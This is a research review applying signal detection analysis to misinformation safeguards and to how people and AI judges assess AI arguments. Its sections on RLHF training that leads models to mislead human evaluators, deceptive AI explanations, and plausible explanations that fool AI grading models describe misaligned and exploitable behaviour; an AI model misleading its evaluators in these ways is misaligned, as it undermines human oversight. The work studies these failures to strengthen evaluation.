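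The statistical models may also matter. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate AUC for each person, and in the 2019 study each person had rated only two true posts and three false ones. AUC compares each true post with each false one, so each score came from only six pairs, and one odd answer could change it a lot. Cohen's d divides the average change by the variation in people's scores, so this noise makes a real gain look smaller. A hierarchical model, which pools information across people, avoids much of the problem. But noise also shrinks the estimate for strictness, so it can't explain why only the first team found people becoming stricter. Running both models on the same experiments would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the choice of studies.

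Stafford finds the larger reanalysis impressive, partly because Simchon and colleagues preregistered it and published their data and code. His main doubt is that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group's false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, training could teach people to spot those signs without helping them much elsewhere. More experiments of the same kind would not remove this flaw. He also points out that Hoes and colleagues, in a 2024 study using data they collected themselves, found that inoculation increased scepticism without improving discrimination.

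The same problem would arise in a study of AI arguments if one team wrote both the lesson on fallacies and the test. Readers might improve only because they had learned that team's idea of what a fallacy looks like.

### The Indian headlines

One study of the game Bad News, by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya in 2023, stood out for its clear gain. It tested 1,002 people from Indian universities, who rated two true and six false Indian headlines before the game and a different set of eight afterwards. An ROC analysis of their data showed that they distinguished true from false headlines better after the game (d = 0.45). But everyone rated the same eight headlines first, so the improvement might have come from an easier second set.

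Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and counterbalanced the headlines. About half rated one set first and the rest started with the other, so any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it (p = .63). The Bayes factor was 0.10, which favours no effect on discrimination by about ten to one. B″D rose from 0.05 to 0.09, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .22).

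These results cast doubt on the original gain, but they don't show that the order of the headlines produced it. If the second set had been easier, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved and the other 76 should have got worse, but neither happened. With 74 people, a gain of 0.45 would have been statistically significant about 97% of the time, so the second study is unlikely to have missed it by chance. Other differences between the studies might explain why the gain didn't appear again. For example, the headlines were older by the time of the second study, and its participants came from an online panel, whereas Iyengar and her colleagues had used several recruiters from affiliated colleges.

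The new study has limits too. Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.30, so they could have missed a smaller gain. They kept the original headlines, only two of which were true in each set, and had no control group. They argue that future control groups should play a similar game with the same material but without the training, because Tetris differs from Bad News in too many ways.

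They also discuss a study of 516 Swedish school students by Axelsson and colleagues, in which average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game (p < .001). They call the effect negligible because its d was 0.06, but a d of 0.06 in 516 students tested twice would give a p of about .17, not below .001. If the students' scores varied as much as those in the Indian study, where the standard deviation was about 0.2, a rise of 0.04 would be a d of about 0.2, which is small but not negligible. Because the study had no control group, the rise might come from practice.

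### Feedback, payment and other safeguards

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why Bad News might not improve discrimination. The game teaches people to recognise false news but teaches them little about recognising true news. The warning signs it teaches may also appear in good journalism, and the researchers cite a study that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. Finally, it teaches explicit rules, while people seem to rely on knowledge that they can't put into words. In an earlier experiment, participants did better than chance at judging headlines even though they said they were mostly guessing or using intuition.

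Feedback might help with the first of these problems. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added an exercise to the end of the game. In their first experiment (191 participants), people doing the exercise rated a headline and chose which manipulation technique, if any, it used. They then learned whether the headline was real or false, whether their rating was right, and which technique it used. A week later, they were more accurate on both true and false items than people who had only played the game. A second experiment (321 participants) with other kinds of feedback had similar results.

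Leder and colleagues also put exercises into the online versions of the games. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise the signal detection results for Bad News. In a sample of 2,558 players, those who only played the game became stricter (d = 0.35), with no significant change in discrimination. Those who also got feedback became stricter by a smaller amount (d = 0.16), and their discrimination improved very slightly (d = 0.06). In another sample, 882 players who got feedback improved their discrimination by 0.19 and became slightly more lenient. A third sample of 419 showed no significant change in either measure.

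Seabrooke and colleagues consider these gains in discrimination negligible. But feedback also cut the added suspicion by about half in the largest sample and reversed it in another. Most of the improvement came from better judgments of true news, where Pfänder and Altay found the larger errors. However, the researchers did not randomly assign players of the online versions to get feedback. They compared people who had played at different times and may have differed in other ways.

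*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, compares safeguards in a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method can compare two safeguards that nobody has tested against each other, as long as both have been tested against something in common, such as no safeguard. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter without improving their discrimination. Accuracy prompts, which remind people to think about whether a claim is true, had no significant effect on either measure. Only paying people for correct answers improved discrimination, and it left their strictness unchanged.

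Being paid doesn't teach people anything about news, so payment probably helped by getting them to use abilities they already had. They may have read more carefully, or stopped giving answers they liked but knew were doubtful. If so, a lesson in spotting false news would have been the wrong remedy.

The result for inoculation agrees with the first reanalysis and conflicts with Simchon and colleagues, but only 2,711 people in the network received inoculation without feedback, while Simchon and colleagues had data from 37,025 people, including control groups. The network also showed no effect of feedback alone, but only 57 people in that comparison received it, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

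A safeguard can also improve people's judgment of only one kind of claim. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false claims that favoured delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to their judgments of true claims or of false claims that supported climate action.

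Pfänder and Altay are running their own reanalysis, which may eventually help to settle the dispute because it starts from a systematic review of the whole field. In June 2025, their *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025) listed 13 experiments from seven papers, with 18,654 participants. These experiments tested safeguards such as labels on false headlines and media literacy lessons, but no inoculation games. Pfänder and Altay concluded then that it was not yet clear whether such safeguards help people tell true news from false or only make them more sceptical.

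The plan in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) could hide some of the effect on strictness. To make the studies comparable, it converts each rating to "accurate" or "not accurate" and drops ratings at the midpoint of the scale. If a warning moves someone's rating of a headline from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, the answer changes from "accurate" to missing, so this person's new caution doesn't count. An analysis that used every point on the scale would count it.

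### Matching the safeguard to the cause

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argue that researchers should find out why people accept false claims before they design a remedy. They distinguish three causes:

- low sensitivity, when people can't tell true claims from false ones
- a low threshold, when people accept too many claims of every kind
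- myside bias, when people accept claims that fit their own views more readily than claims that don't

Sensitivity is measured with d′ and the threshold with c. Myside bias is calculated as c for claims that go against a person's views minus c for claims that agree with them.

The cause can differ between tasks even when the people and the claims are the same. In one study of American Democrats and Republicans, participants judged quite accurately whether political claims were true. When asked whether they would share the claims, they were as willing to share false ones as true ones, although they were much more reluctant to share anything than to call it true. Myside bias was strong in both tasks. Training these people to spot false claims would probably do little to change what they share, because they could already spot many of them and were no less willing to share them. Gawronski, Ng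 and colleagues (2026) review the wider research in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* and also ask what makes each factor high or low. People who are more confident in their beliefs, for instance, show more myside bias but are no worse at telling true from false.

In Pfänder and Altay's data, people were also much more sceptical of political news that went against their side than of news that supported it, a difference of 0.78. How well they told true from false differed by only 0.08 between the two kinds of news, which was not statistically significant. Believable conclusions had a similar effect, on average, in the syllogism studies.

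Reporting only one d′ and one c can hide myside bias completely. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1 for every kind of claim, but uses a lenient cut-off for claims that suit their views and an equally strict one for claims that don't. The table shows what a researcher would see in a test with equal numbers of both kinds of claim.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
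| Claims that suit the reader's views | 84% | 50% | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Claims that go against them | 50% | 16% | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Both kinds together | 67% | 33% | 0.88 | 0.00 |

In the combined results, the reader seems to have no bias and slightly poor discrimination. A researcher might respond with a lesson on spotting false claims, when the reader's problem is the double standard. If a safeguard removed the double standard, the combined d′ would rise from 0.88 to 1, which would look like better discrimination even though the reader's ability had not changed.

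For this reason, Gawronski and colleagues recommend testing people with both true and false claims, some of each that suit the participants' views and some that don't. Researchers should first check whether the safeguard makes people accept fewer false claims, and then which of the three factors changed. In their view, a safeguard should never lower sensitivity, but it doesn't always have to raise it, since people who already tell true from false well may need help only with their myside bias.

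The studies in the first reanalysis did not vary whether the news suited the participants' views. Gawronski and colleagues point out that the games could therefore have increased myside bias without anyone noticing. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) later tested a closely related question with the game Bad News. Before playing, people found misleading headlines more reliable when they appeared to come from a publisher on their own political side. Afterwards, they were better at recognising misleading headlines as unreliable, whichever side the publisher was on. The result is encouraging, but it concerns trust in publishers and misleading headlines, so it doesn't show whether players also became warier of true news from the other side.

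Removing myside bias helps more when most of the claims a person reads suit their views. If the reader in the table used the same neutral cut-off for every claim, they would accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. In the balanced test, this lowers the share of false claims accepted by only two percentage points. But if four in five of the claims they read suit their views, as might happen on a social media feed, it lowers that share from 43% to 31%. It also lowers the share of true claims they accept from 77% to 69%, because agreement with their views had led them to accept many of those.

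## What changes how people judge AI arguments when there is no safeguard?

To tell whether a safeguard helps, we need to know how well people judge AI arguments without one and what makes them better or worse at it. Few studies measure this as sensitivity and bias. Some show people only unsound arguments, so they have no hit rate, and others show both kinds but report average ratings. The clearest signal detection result comes from a study in which AI models, not people, judged the arguments.

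### Who readers think wrote the argument

In January 2026, Nahar and colleagues had 505 people in the United States rate the reasoning in 32 comments on news articles, from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy, so the study has both kinds of item that signal detection analysis needs. The researchers told one group that a human had written the comments, a second that an AI had, a third that a human had with AI assistance, and a fourth that an AI had with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the source. The same comments appeared under every label, and people had written all of them with AI assistance.

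| Label | Mean rating, sound comments | Mean rating, fallacious comments | Gap | Lowest d′ that allows this gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The labels hardly affected ratings of the sound comments. Readers rated the fallacious ones almost a full point higher when they thought that a human was the main author than when they had no label (p < .001), so the human label made them miss more fallacies. The "AI" label made no detectable difference to these ratings compared with no label (p = .52).

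The two mixed labels had very different effects. When the researchers asked participants how they thought the comments had been produced, people took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined.

The gap is the sum of H − F over the scale's four cut-offs. If the curves are normal and equally wide, H − F can be at most 2Φ(d′/2) − 1 at any one cut-off, so the gap can be at most four times that amount. A gap of 1.47 therefore needs a d′ of at least 0.96. The last column of the table gives this minimum d′ for each label.

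However, a small gap between average ratings does not prove that d′ was small. Suppose that readers with a d′ of 0.96 gave almost every comment a 3 or a 4. They might give about 36% of the fallacious comments a 4 and nearly all the rest a 3, while giving 73% of the sound ones at least a 4. The averages would be 3.35 for fallacious comments and 3.78 for sound ones, almost the same as in the "human" group. This explanation would require the label to make people stop using the rest of the scale, which seems unlikely.

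Simple leniency doesn't fit the ratings either. The no-label averages match those expected from readers with a d′ of 1.35 and evenly spaced cut-offs, 0.8 of a standard deviation apart. If those readers lowered all their cut-offs until fallacious comments averaged 3.35, the average for sound comments would rise from 3.87 to more than 4.5, but in the experiment it fell slightly, to 3.77. Most likely, people became worse at telling the two kinds apart. An ROC analysis could test this, because Nahar and colleagues have made their data public. Each person rated 16 comments of each kind, so an individual AUC would rest on 256 pairs, compared with 14 in the reanalysis of the *Bad News* game.

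People may have read less carefully when they believed a human wrote the comments. Those who saw either of the two "human" labels finished in about 25 minutes, and the others took about 28, a difference of roughly six seconds per comment. Skimming would raise the ratings of fallacious comments, because readers could miss the planted flaws, but it would not change the ratings of sound comments, which have no planted flaws. The timing is only weak evidence of less careful reading, since people may also finish sooner because they like what they read.

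Readers did not seem to notice that they were missing more. Their confidence in their ratings was about 3.9 out of 5 for both kinds of comment and did not differ between the labels. The effect on ratings remained when the researchers left out the 90 people who misremembered which label they had seen.

The study gives two baselines for testing a safeguard, depending on who readers think wrote the arguments. Readers who are told that the arguments come from an AI are relatively good at spotting fallacies, but those who read AI text under a colleague's name may be much worse. Both baselines are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, because participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and half of the arguments they saw were fallacious.

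### Explanations for false claims

Danry and colleagues studied the arguments an AI gives for its own verdicts. Each of 589 people rated 20 statements, either all news headlines or all trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After rating each statement, they saw feedback from an AI and could change their rating. Some people saw only a verdict, and others also saw an explanation. Everyone received honest feedback on some statements and deceptive feedback on others, where the AI called a true statement false or a false one true.

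Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts without an explanation did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did. If people accept deceptive explanations more readily than honest ones, their d′ for explanations is below zero, because unsound arguments seem more convincing to them on average than sound ones.

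However, the measure of persuasion may exaggerate this. Suppose someone correctly gives a true headline a 4 before seeing an explanation. An honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, to 5, but a deceptive one can lower it by three, to 1. If people start out better than chance, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings. A fairer comparison would use only statements that people first rated 3, because either kind of explanation can move those ratings by up to two points.

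The experiment included true and false statements and honest and deceptive explanations, so sensitivity can be separated from bias. The simplest way would be to calculate d′ and c for the statements before and after the feedback. An honest explanation that made true and false statements easier to tell apart would raise d′, and a deceptive one that made them harder to tell apart would lower it. The criterion, c, would change only if people became more inclined to answer "true", or more inclined to answer "false", whatever the statement.

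Some of the explanations seemed to support the verdict but were logically invalid. People found these less credible, which weakened the deception. They could therefore detect some faulty inferences without training. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

Such teaching would leave people exposed to explanations that are valid but have a false premise. In one of the researchers' examples, an AI defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It asserts that freeze-drying and chromatography, two real steps in making vaccines, release carbon monoxide and so worsen the climate. There is no evidence that these steps emit significant amounts of greenhouse gas. To find the flaw, a reader would need to know something about vaccine production or look it up.

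Neither reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, however, found that reflective thinkers were better at judging headlines. The two results are compatible if reflection mainly helps people use what they already know, and an explanation gives them new claims they cannot check.

### Emotional wording

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* varied the style of arguments instead of their source. A language model added emotional content to five types of fallacious argument, such as circular claims and attacks on a person's character, usually without changing the reasoning. One argument said that more and more people keep ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful pets. The model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching them dart playfully around the room.

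People were worse at detecting fallacies in the emotional versions. Their accuracy in judging whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5%, and their score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. Both drops are relative, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to 75.6%. The emotional versions seemed only slightly more convincing than the originals.

The researchers prepared 1,000 arguments for this comparison, all from fallacious originals, and left 200 in their first wording. Fallacious arguments can give a false-alarm rate but not a hit rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate would rise from 20% to 24.4%, which raises z(F) by 0.15. If emotional wording makes every argument more appealing, z(H) would rise by the same amount and d′ would stay the same. If it only distracts people from flaws, d′ would fall by 0.15. The researchers would have to add emotional content to sound arguments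 as well to find out which is right.

Faulty labels could also explain part of the drop, because about one in nine of the rewritten arguments that annotators checked no longer contained the original fallacy. Suppose that people recognise 80% of the original fallacies, that 11% of the rewritten arguments no longer contain one, and that people call 40% of those fallacious. Overall accuracy would then fall from 80% to 75.6%, the same drop as in the example, even if the emotional wording fooled nobody. The share of faulty labels in the experiment was probably lower than 11%, because the researchers used that check to choose the best models and rewriting styles.

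The kind of emotion also seemed to matter. People did better when they reported that an argument made them feel enjoyment than when they reported fear or sadness. These results are correlations, because the emotions were self-reported and often differed from the intended ones. People may, for example, feel less afraid of a frightening argument once they have found its flaw.

### Answers trained for approval

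AI developers can also make wrong answers more convincing without meaning to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. They then trained the model with human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it led people to accept more of its wrong answers as correct. The models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

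In this study, the training changed the answers but not the evaluators. It moved the curve for wrong answers towards the convincing end of the scale. If it moved the curve for correct answers just as far, d′ would stay the same and c would fall, so evaluators would seem more lenient although their standards had not changed. If it moved only the curve for wrong answers, d′ would fall. In both cases, we would expect evaluators to approve more wrong answers.

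### Fourteen AI judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation. Their judges were 14 AI models that process both images and text, a type that developers increasingly use to grade the output of other models. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that are not there. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct, so the researchers could calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

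The judges saw each answer alone and then with different kinds of text. One was a plain justification of 80 to 100 words. Another was the step-by-step reasoning the model produced with its answer. A third was that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and threats. The two controls were generic filler about "key visual elements" and reasoning for a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

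| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

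Plausible explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They lowered the rejection rate for correct answers nearly as much, so the judges accepted more answers of both kinds but became no better or worse at telling them apart. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' extra successes on correct answers nearly offset their extra mistakes on wrong ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanations made little difference.

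The result for c is more certain than the result for d′. With plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in c runs from −0.50 to −0.29, and the one for d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Without an explanation, the d′ computed from the average rates is only about 0.54, so the interval for d′ includes both a loss of nearly a third and a gain of nearly half. The change in d′ also differed between models. Justifications raised it by 0.50 for GPT-5.6 Luna and lowered it by 0.28 for Gemini 3 Flash.

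Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations lower judges' threshold for accepting an answer. As with belief bias, the same results would appear if the threshold stayed the same and explanations made every answer seem better. The controls support the second interpretation. If the mere presence of an explanation made judges lenient, generic filler should have done so too, but it made them slightly stricter, and reasoning about another question made them much stricter. The judges therefore responded to how well the text supported the answer, and they gave wrong answers as much credit for that support as correct ones.

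The effect extended beyond doubtful cases. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. They accepted 10% when filler was added instead, which shows how much verdicts vary anyway. A small, uniform change in the cut-off for accepting answers would mainly affect those a judge had called "probably incorrect". However, some judges rarely used the two "probably" options, so their "definitely incorrect" may not have indicated much confidence.

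Persuasion techniques added nothing on average to the effect of a plain justification. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats lowered it by 15.2 points and an information-dense style by 14.4. If people respond as these judges did, warning them to watch for manipulative language would not address this problem.

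The researchers found the same pattern in a second set of 240 answers, half of them wrong, about which object in a photograph fits a description. This set was easier for the judges. The average rates of the 12 judges give a d′ of 1.71 and a c of −0.24 without an explanation, and a d′ of 1.94 and a c of −0.78 with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, right or wrong, d′ was 1.81 and c fell to −0.90. The box gave no information about whether the answer was correct, but with both the justification and the box, the judges accepted half of the wrong answers, up from 27% with neither.

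In a third test, the judges saw wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. Persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The judges were shown no correct answers, so the drop could come from a lower d′ or a lower c. The test does show that a judge can accept a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly itself.

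### Telling the judges to be careful

Cai and colleagues then tried to protect ten of the judges by adding one sentence to their instructions. Of the two most effective sentences, one told the judge to be conservative in accepting the answer, and the other told it to work out its own answer before checking the proposed one. They report the effects as changes in rejection rates. The last two columns below show d′ and c for the persuasive explanations, calculated from those rates for each judge and then averaged.

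| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.57 | −0.54 |
| Explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.58 | −1.01 |
| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.64 | −0.88 |
| Explanation, "solve first" | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.59 | −0.92 |

The instruction to be conservative undid a little over a quarter of the explanations' effect on c, and the instruction to solve first undid about a fifth. Neither changed d′ much. The instruction to be conservative raised it by about 0.06, which is too little to mean anything with only 180 questions. With step-by-step reasoning, d′ calculated from the average rates was 0.59 with either instruction or with none.

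Cai and colleagues describe the results more favourably. They say that the two instructions raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, and the acceptance of correct answers by 11% and 12%. But the rejection figures compare the instructions with explanations alone, while the acceptance figures compare them with no explanations. Compared with explanations alone, the instructions lowered the acceptance of correct answers from 88.7% to 85.7% and 86.7%, so they made the judges reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

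The three Gemma models account for about nine-tenths of the average change in c under the "be conservative" instruction, and most of the other models hardly responded. In the clearest example, Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of the wrong answers with the instruction, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of the correct ones, up from 9.8%. Its c rose from −0.97 to −0.36, while its d′ stayed at 0.64. Like Safeguard A in the earlier invented example, the instruction made the model reject more answers without making it better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

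Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it, or that the explanation might be persuasive, had even less effect. Under either instruction, the average rejection rate for wrong answers rose by less than one percentage point.

The first experiment did not fairly test the idea of having judges solve the problem first. The judges were models that had to reply with a single letter, with their reasoning set to the lowest level available, so they had little chance to work anything out before answering. In a separate experiment, six of the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 points without written reasoning. But the instructions did not ask the judges to find their own answer before looking at the proposed one.

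### Would people respond the same way?

The AI-judge study is a good model for an experiment on people, but there is reason to doubt that people would give the same results. Nahar and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their news comments, under the same five labels. The labels barely changed the models' gap between sound and fallacious comments. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the gap stayed between 1.17 and 1.34, while for people it ranged from 0.42 to 1.47. A cue that strongly affects people can therefore have little effect on models, and the reverse may also be true.

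People and models also missed different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas. The models were more easily misled by appeals to nature and tradition, and gave false dilemmas some of their lowest ratings. A plausible explanation might likewise help or mislead people and models in different cases, and its effect on d′ could differ between them even if it made both more likely to accept arguments.

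The judges also had to check text against a picture, which some of these models do poorly. When Cai and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank ones, the judges' d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons, so they were using the pictures. Yet even with the real pictures and no explanation, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A person who can read the value off a chart can directly test an explanation, but has no such check on an argument about a medical treatment or a clause in a lease, and may depend on the text as much as the models did.

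Finally, the judges had no preference about which answer was true. In the studies of news and syllogisms, people's criterion depended on whether a claim suited them or seemed believable. An explanation may therefore have a different effect when people welcome its conclusion than when they don't.

The human results so far only partly agree with the AI-judge study. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people also moved towards false claims when an AI explained them. But the effect of the "human" label looks like a loss of sensitivity, which explanations did not clearly cause in the AI judges. Cai and colleagues had four people check 60 of their items, but only for clear questions and readable, coherent explanations. They did not ask these people whether they would accept the answers. Those judgments would have given the first human hit and false-alarm rates for the same material.

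## Do safeguards for users of AI improve discrimination, or only make people reject more?

Few experiments on safeguards for AI users report d′ and c. Most measure reliance, which is whether people act on what the AI tells them, and describe its failures as overreliance and underreliance. Both can be expressed in terms of hits and false alarms, so d′ and c can often be calculated from the published rates.

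### Overreliance and underreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, for example by accepting an incorrect answer. Underreliance is the opposite failure, such as ignoring an accurate recommendation. If accepting a correct answer counts as a hit, overreliance is a false alarm and underreliance is a miss.

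| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Hit | Miss (underreliance) |
| AI is wrong | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

Some cases of overreliance and underreliance don't fit the table. Ibrahim and colleagues also call it overreliance when someone hands the AI a task they should do themselves, even if the AI does it well. Underreliance includes giving up AI altogether, and people who do that never see an answer to accept or reject.

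A finding that a safeguard "reduced overreliance" therefore means only that the false-alarm rate fell, as it did with both Safeguard A and Safeguard B in the earlier invented example.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong. Of the 18 studies in its main table, only one, by Pak and colleagues, measured sensitivity and response bias as outcomes. That study varied how polite a chatbot was while people took a difficult quiz, so it did not test a safeguard.

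No experiment seems to have reported both sensitivity and response bias for people judging AI arguments about philosophical or other conceptual questions. The closest study in the review may be by Bo and colleagues, who gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that left readers to work out the answer, and measured overreliance and appropriate reliance. The evidence below therefore comes from tasks with an answer key, such as diagnoses, shopping decisions and news items.

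### What people do when they disagree with an AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, made with and without AI advice. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, news headlines and possibly fake hotel reviews. The researchers counted accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. They calculated both rates only for cases where the person and the AI disagreed, because someone who already agrees with the AI has no advice to take.

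People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Their reluctance lowered their accuracy, because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled analysis. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

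The researchers conclude that AI advice does worse because people cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice, and because they take too little of it. Based on the published rates, taking too little advice appears to explain most of the difference. The table compares the two ways of settling a disagreement.

| Who decides | Sides with the AI when it is right (H) | Sides with the AI when it is wrong (F) | d′ | c |
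|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person, who has not seen it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The second person sided with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong, and was hardly better at telling when it was right. The values of d′ are rough because the rates are averages over very different tasks, but the change in c is much too large to come from rounding. The confirmation tree shows how much accuracy people can lose through a badly placed cut-off, but it is not a safeguard in the sense used here, since the second person never judges the AI's output.

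Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in d′ or c between people who performed well on their own and those who performed poorly, although one might expect poor performers to take more advice.

They also built a model that predicts accuracy from the two rates. If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, a person who sees the AI's advice is right with probability:

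pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second those where the person is right and rejects bad advice, and the third those where the person is wrong and accepts good advice. The model correctly predicted whether advice or the confirmation tree would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This result does not support the bell curves assumed in calculating d′ and c, because the formula uses H and F directly and would work equally well if the curves had another shape.

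### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such features with AI suggestions about nutrition and found that the features can reduce overreliance. This result concerns F, and people who have committed to an answer may simply be less likely to change it, whether or not the AI is right.

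The data from Berger and colleagues fit that suspicion. In five of their datasets, the same people judged each case alone before they judged it with advice. Across all ten datasets, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice.

However, the reanalysis does not show that deciding first made people strict, because it didn't compare them with people who saw the AI's answer first. One of the original experiments, which asked people to predict whether offenders would be arrested again, included such a group, but Berger and colleagues used only the people who predicted first.

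Committing to an answer could cause a further problem when the AI offers an argument. In the syllogism experiments, people accepted arguments more readily when they believed the conclusion. A reader who has just written down an opinion on a moral question has a new reason to accept an argument that agrees with it and to resist one that doesn't. Asking readers whether a particular step follows before they see the AI's verdict on it might avoid this, but nobody seems to have tried it in an experiment that measures both d′ and c.

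### Warnings

General warnings are among the easiest safeguards for an organisation to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find that they have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, disclaimers and information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false AI-written claims.

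Counting only how often people take advice can miss an improvement in judgment. Suppose people accept 70% of good advice and 50% of bad advice without a warning, and 80% and 40% with a warning. If half of the advice is good, they accept 60% of all advice in both conditions, even though d′ rises from 0.52 to 1.10. If a warning does not change how often people take advice, it has therefore probably not made them much stricter, but researchers cannot tell how it affected discrimination unless they count good and bad advice separately.

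Warnings that say where an AI tends to fail look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system often got wrong. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people catch errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains.

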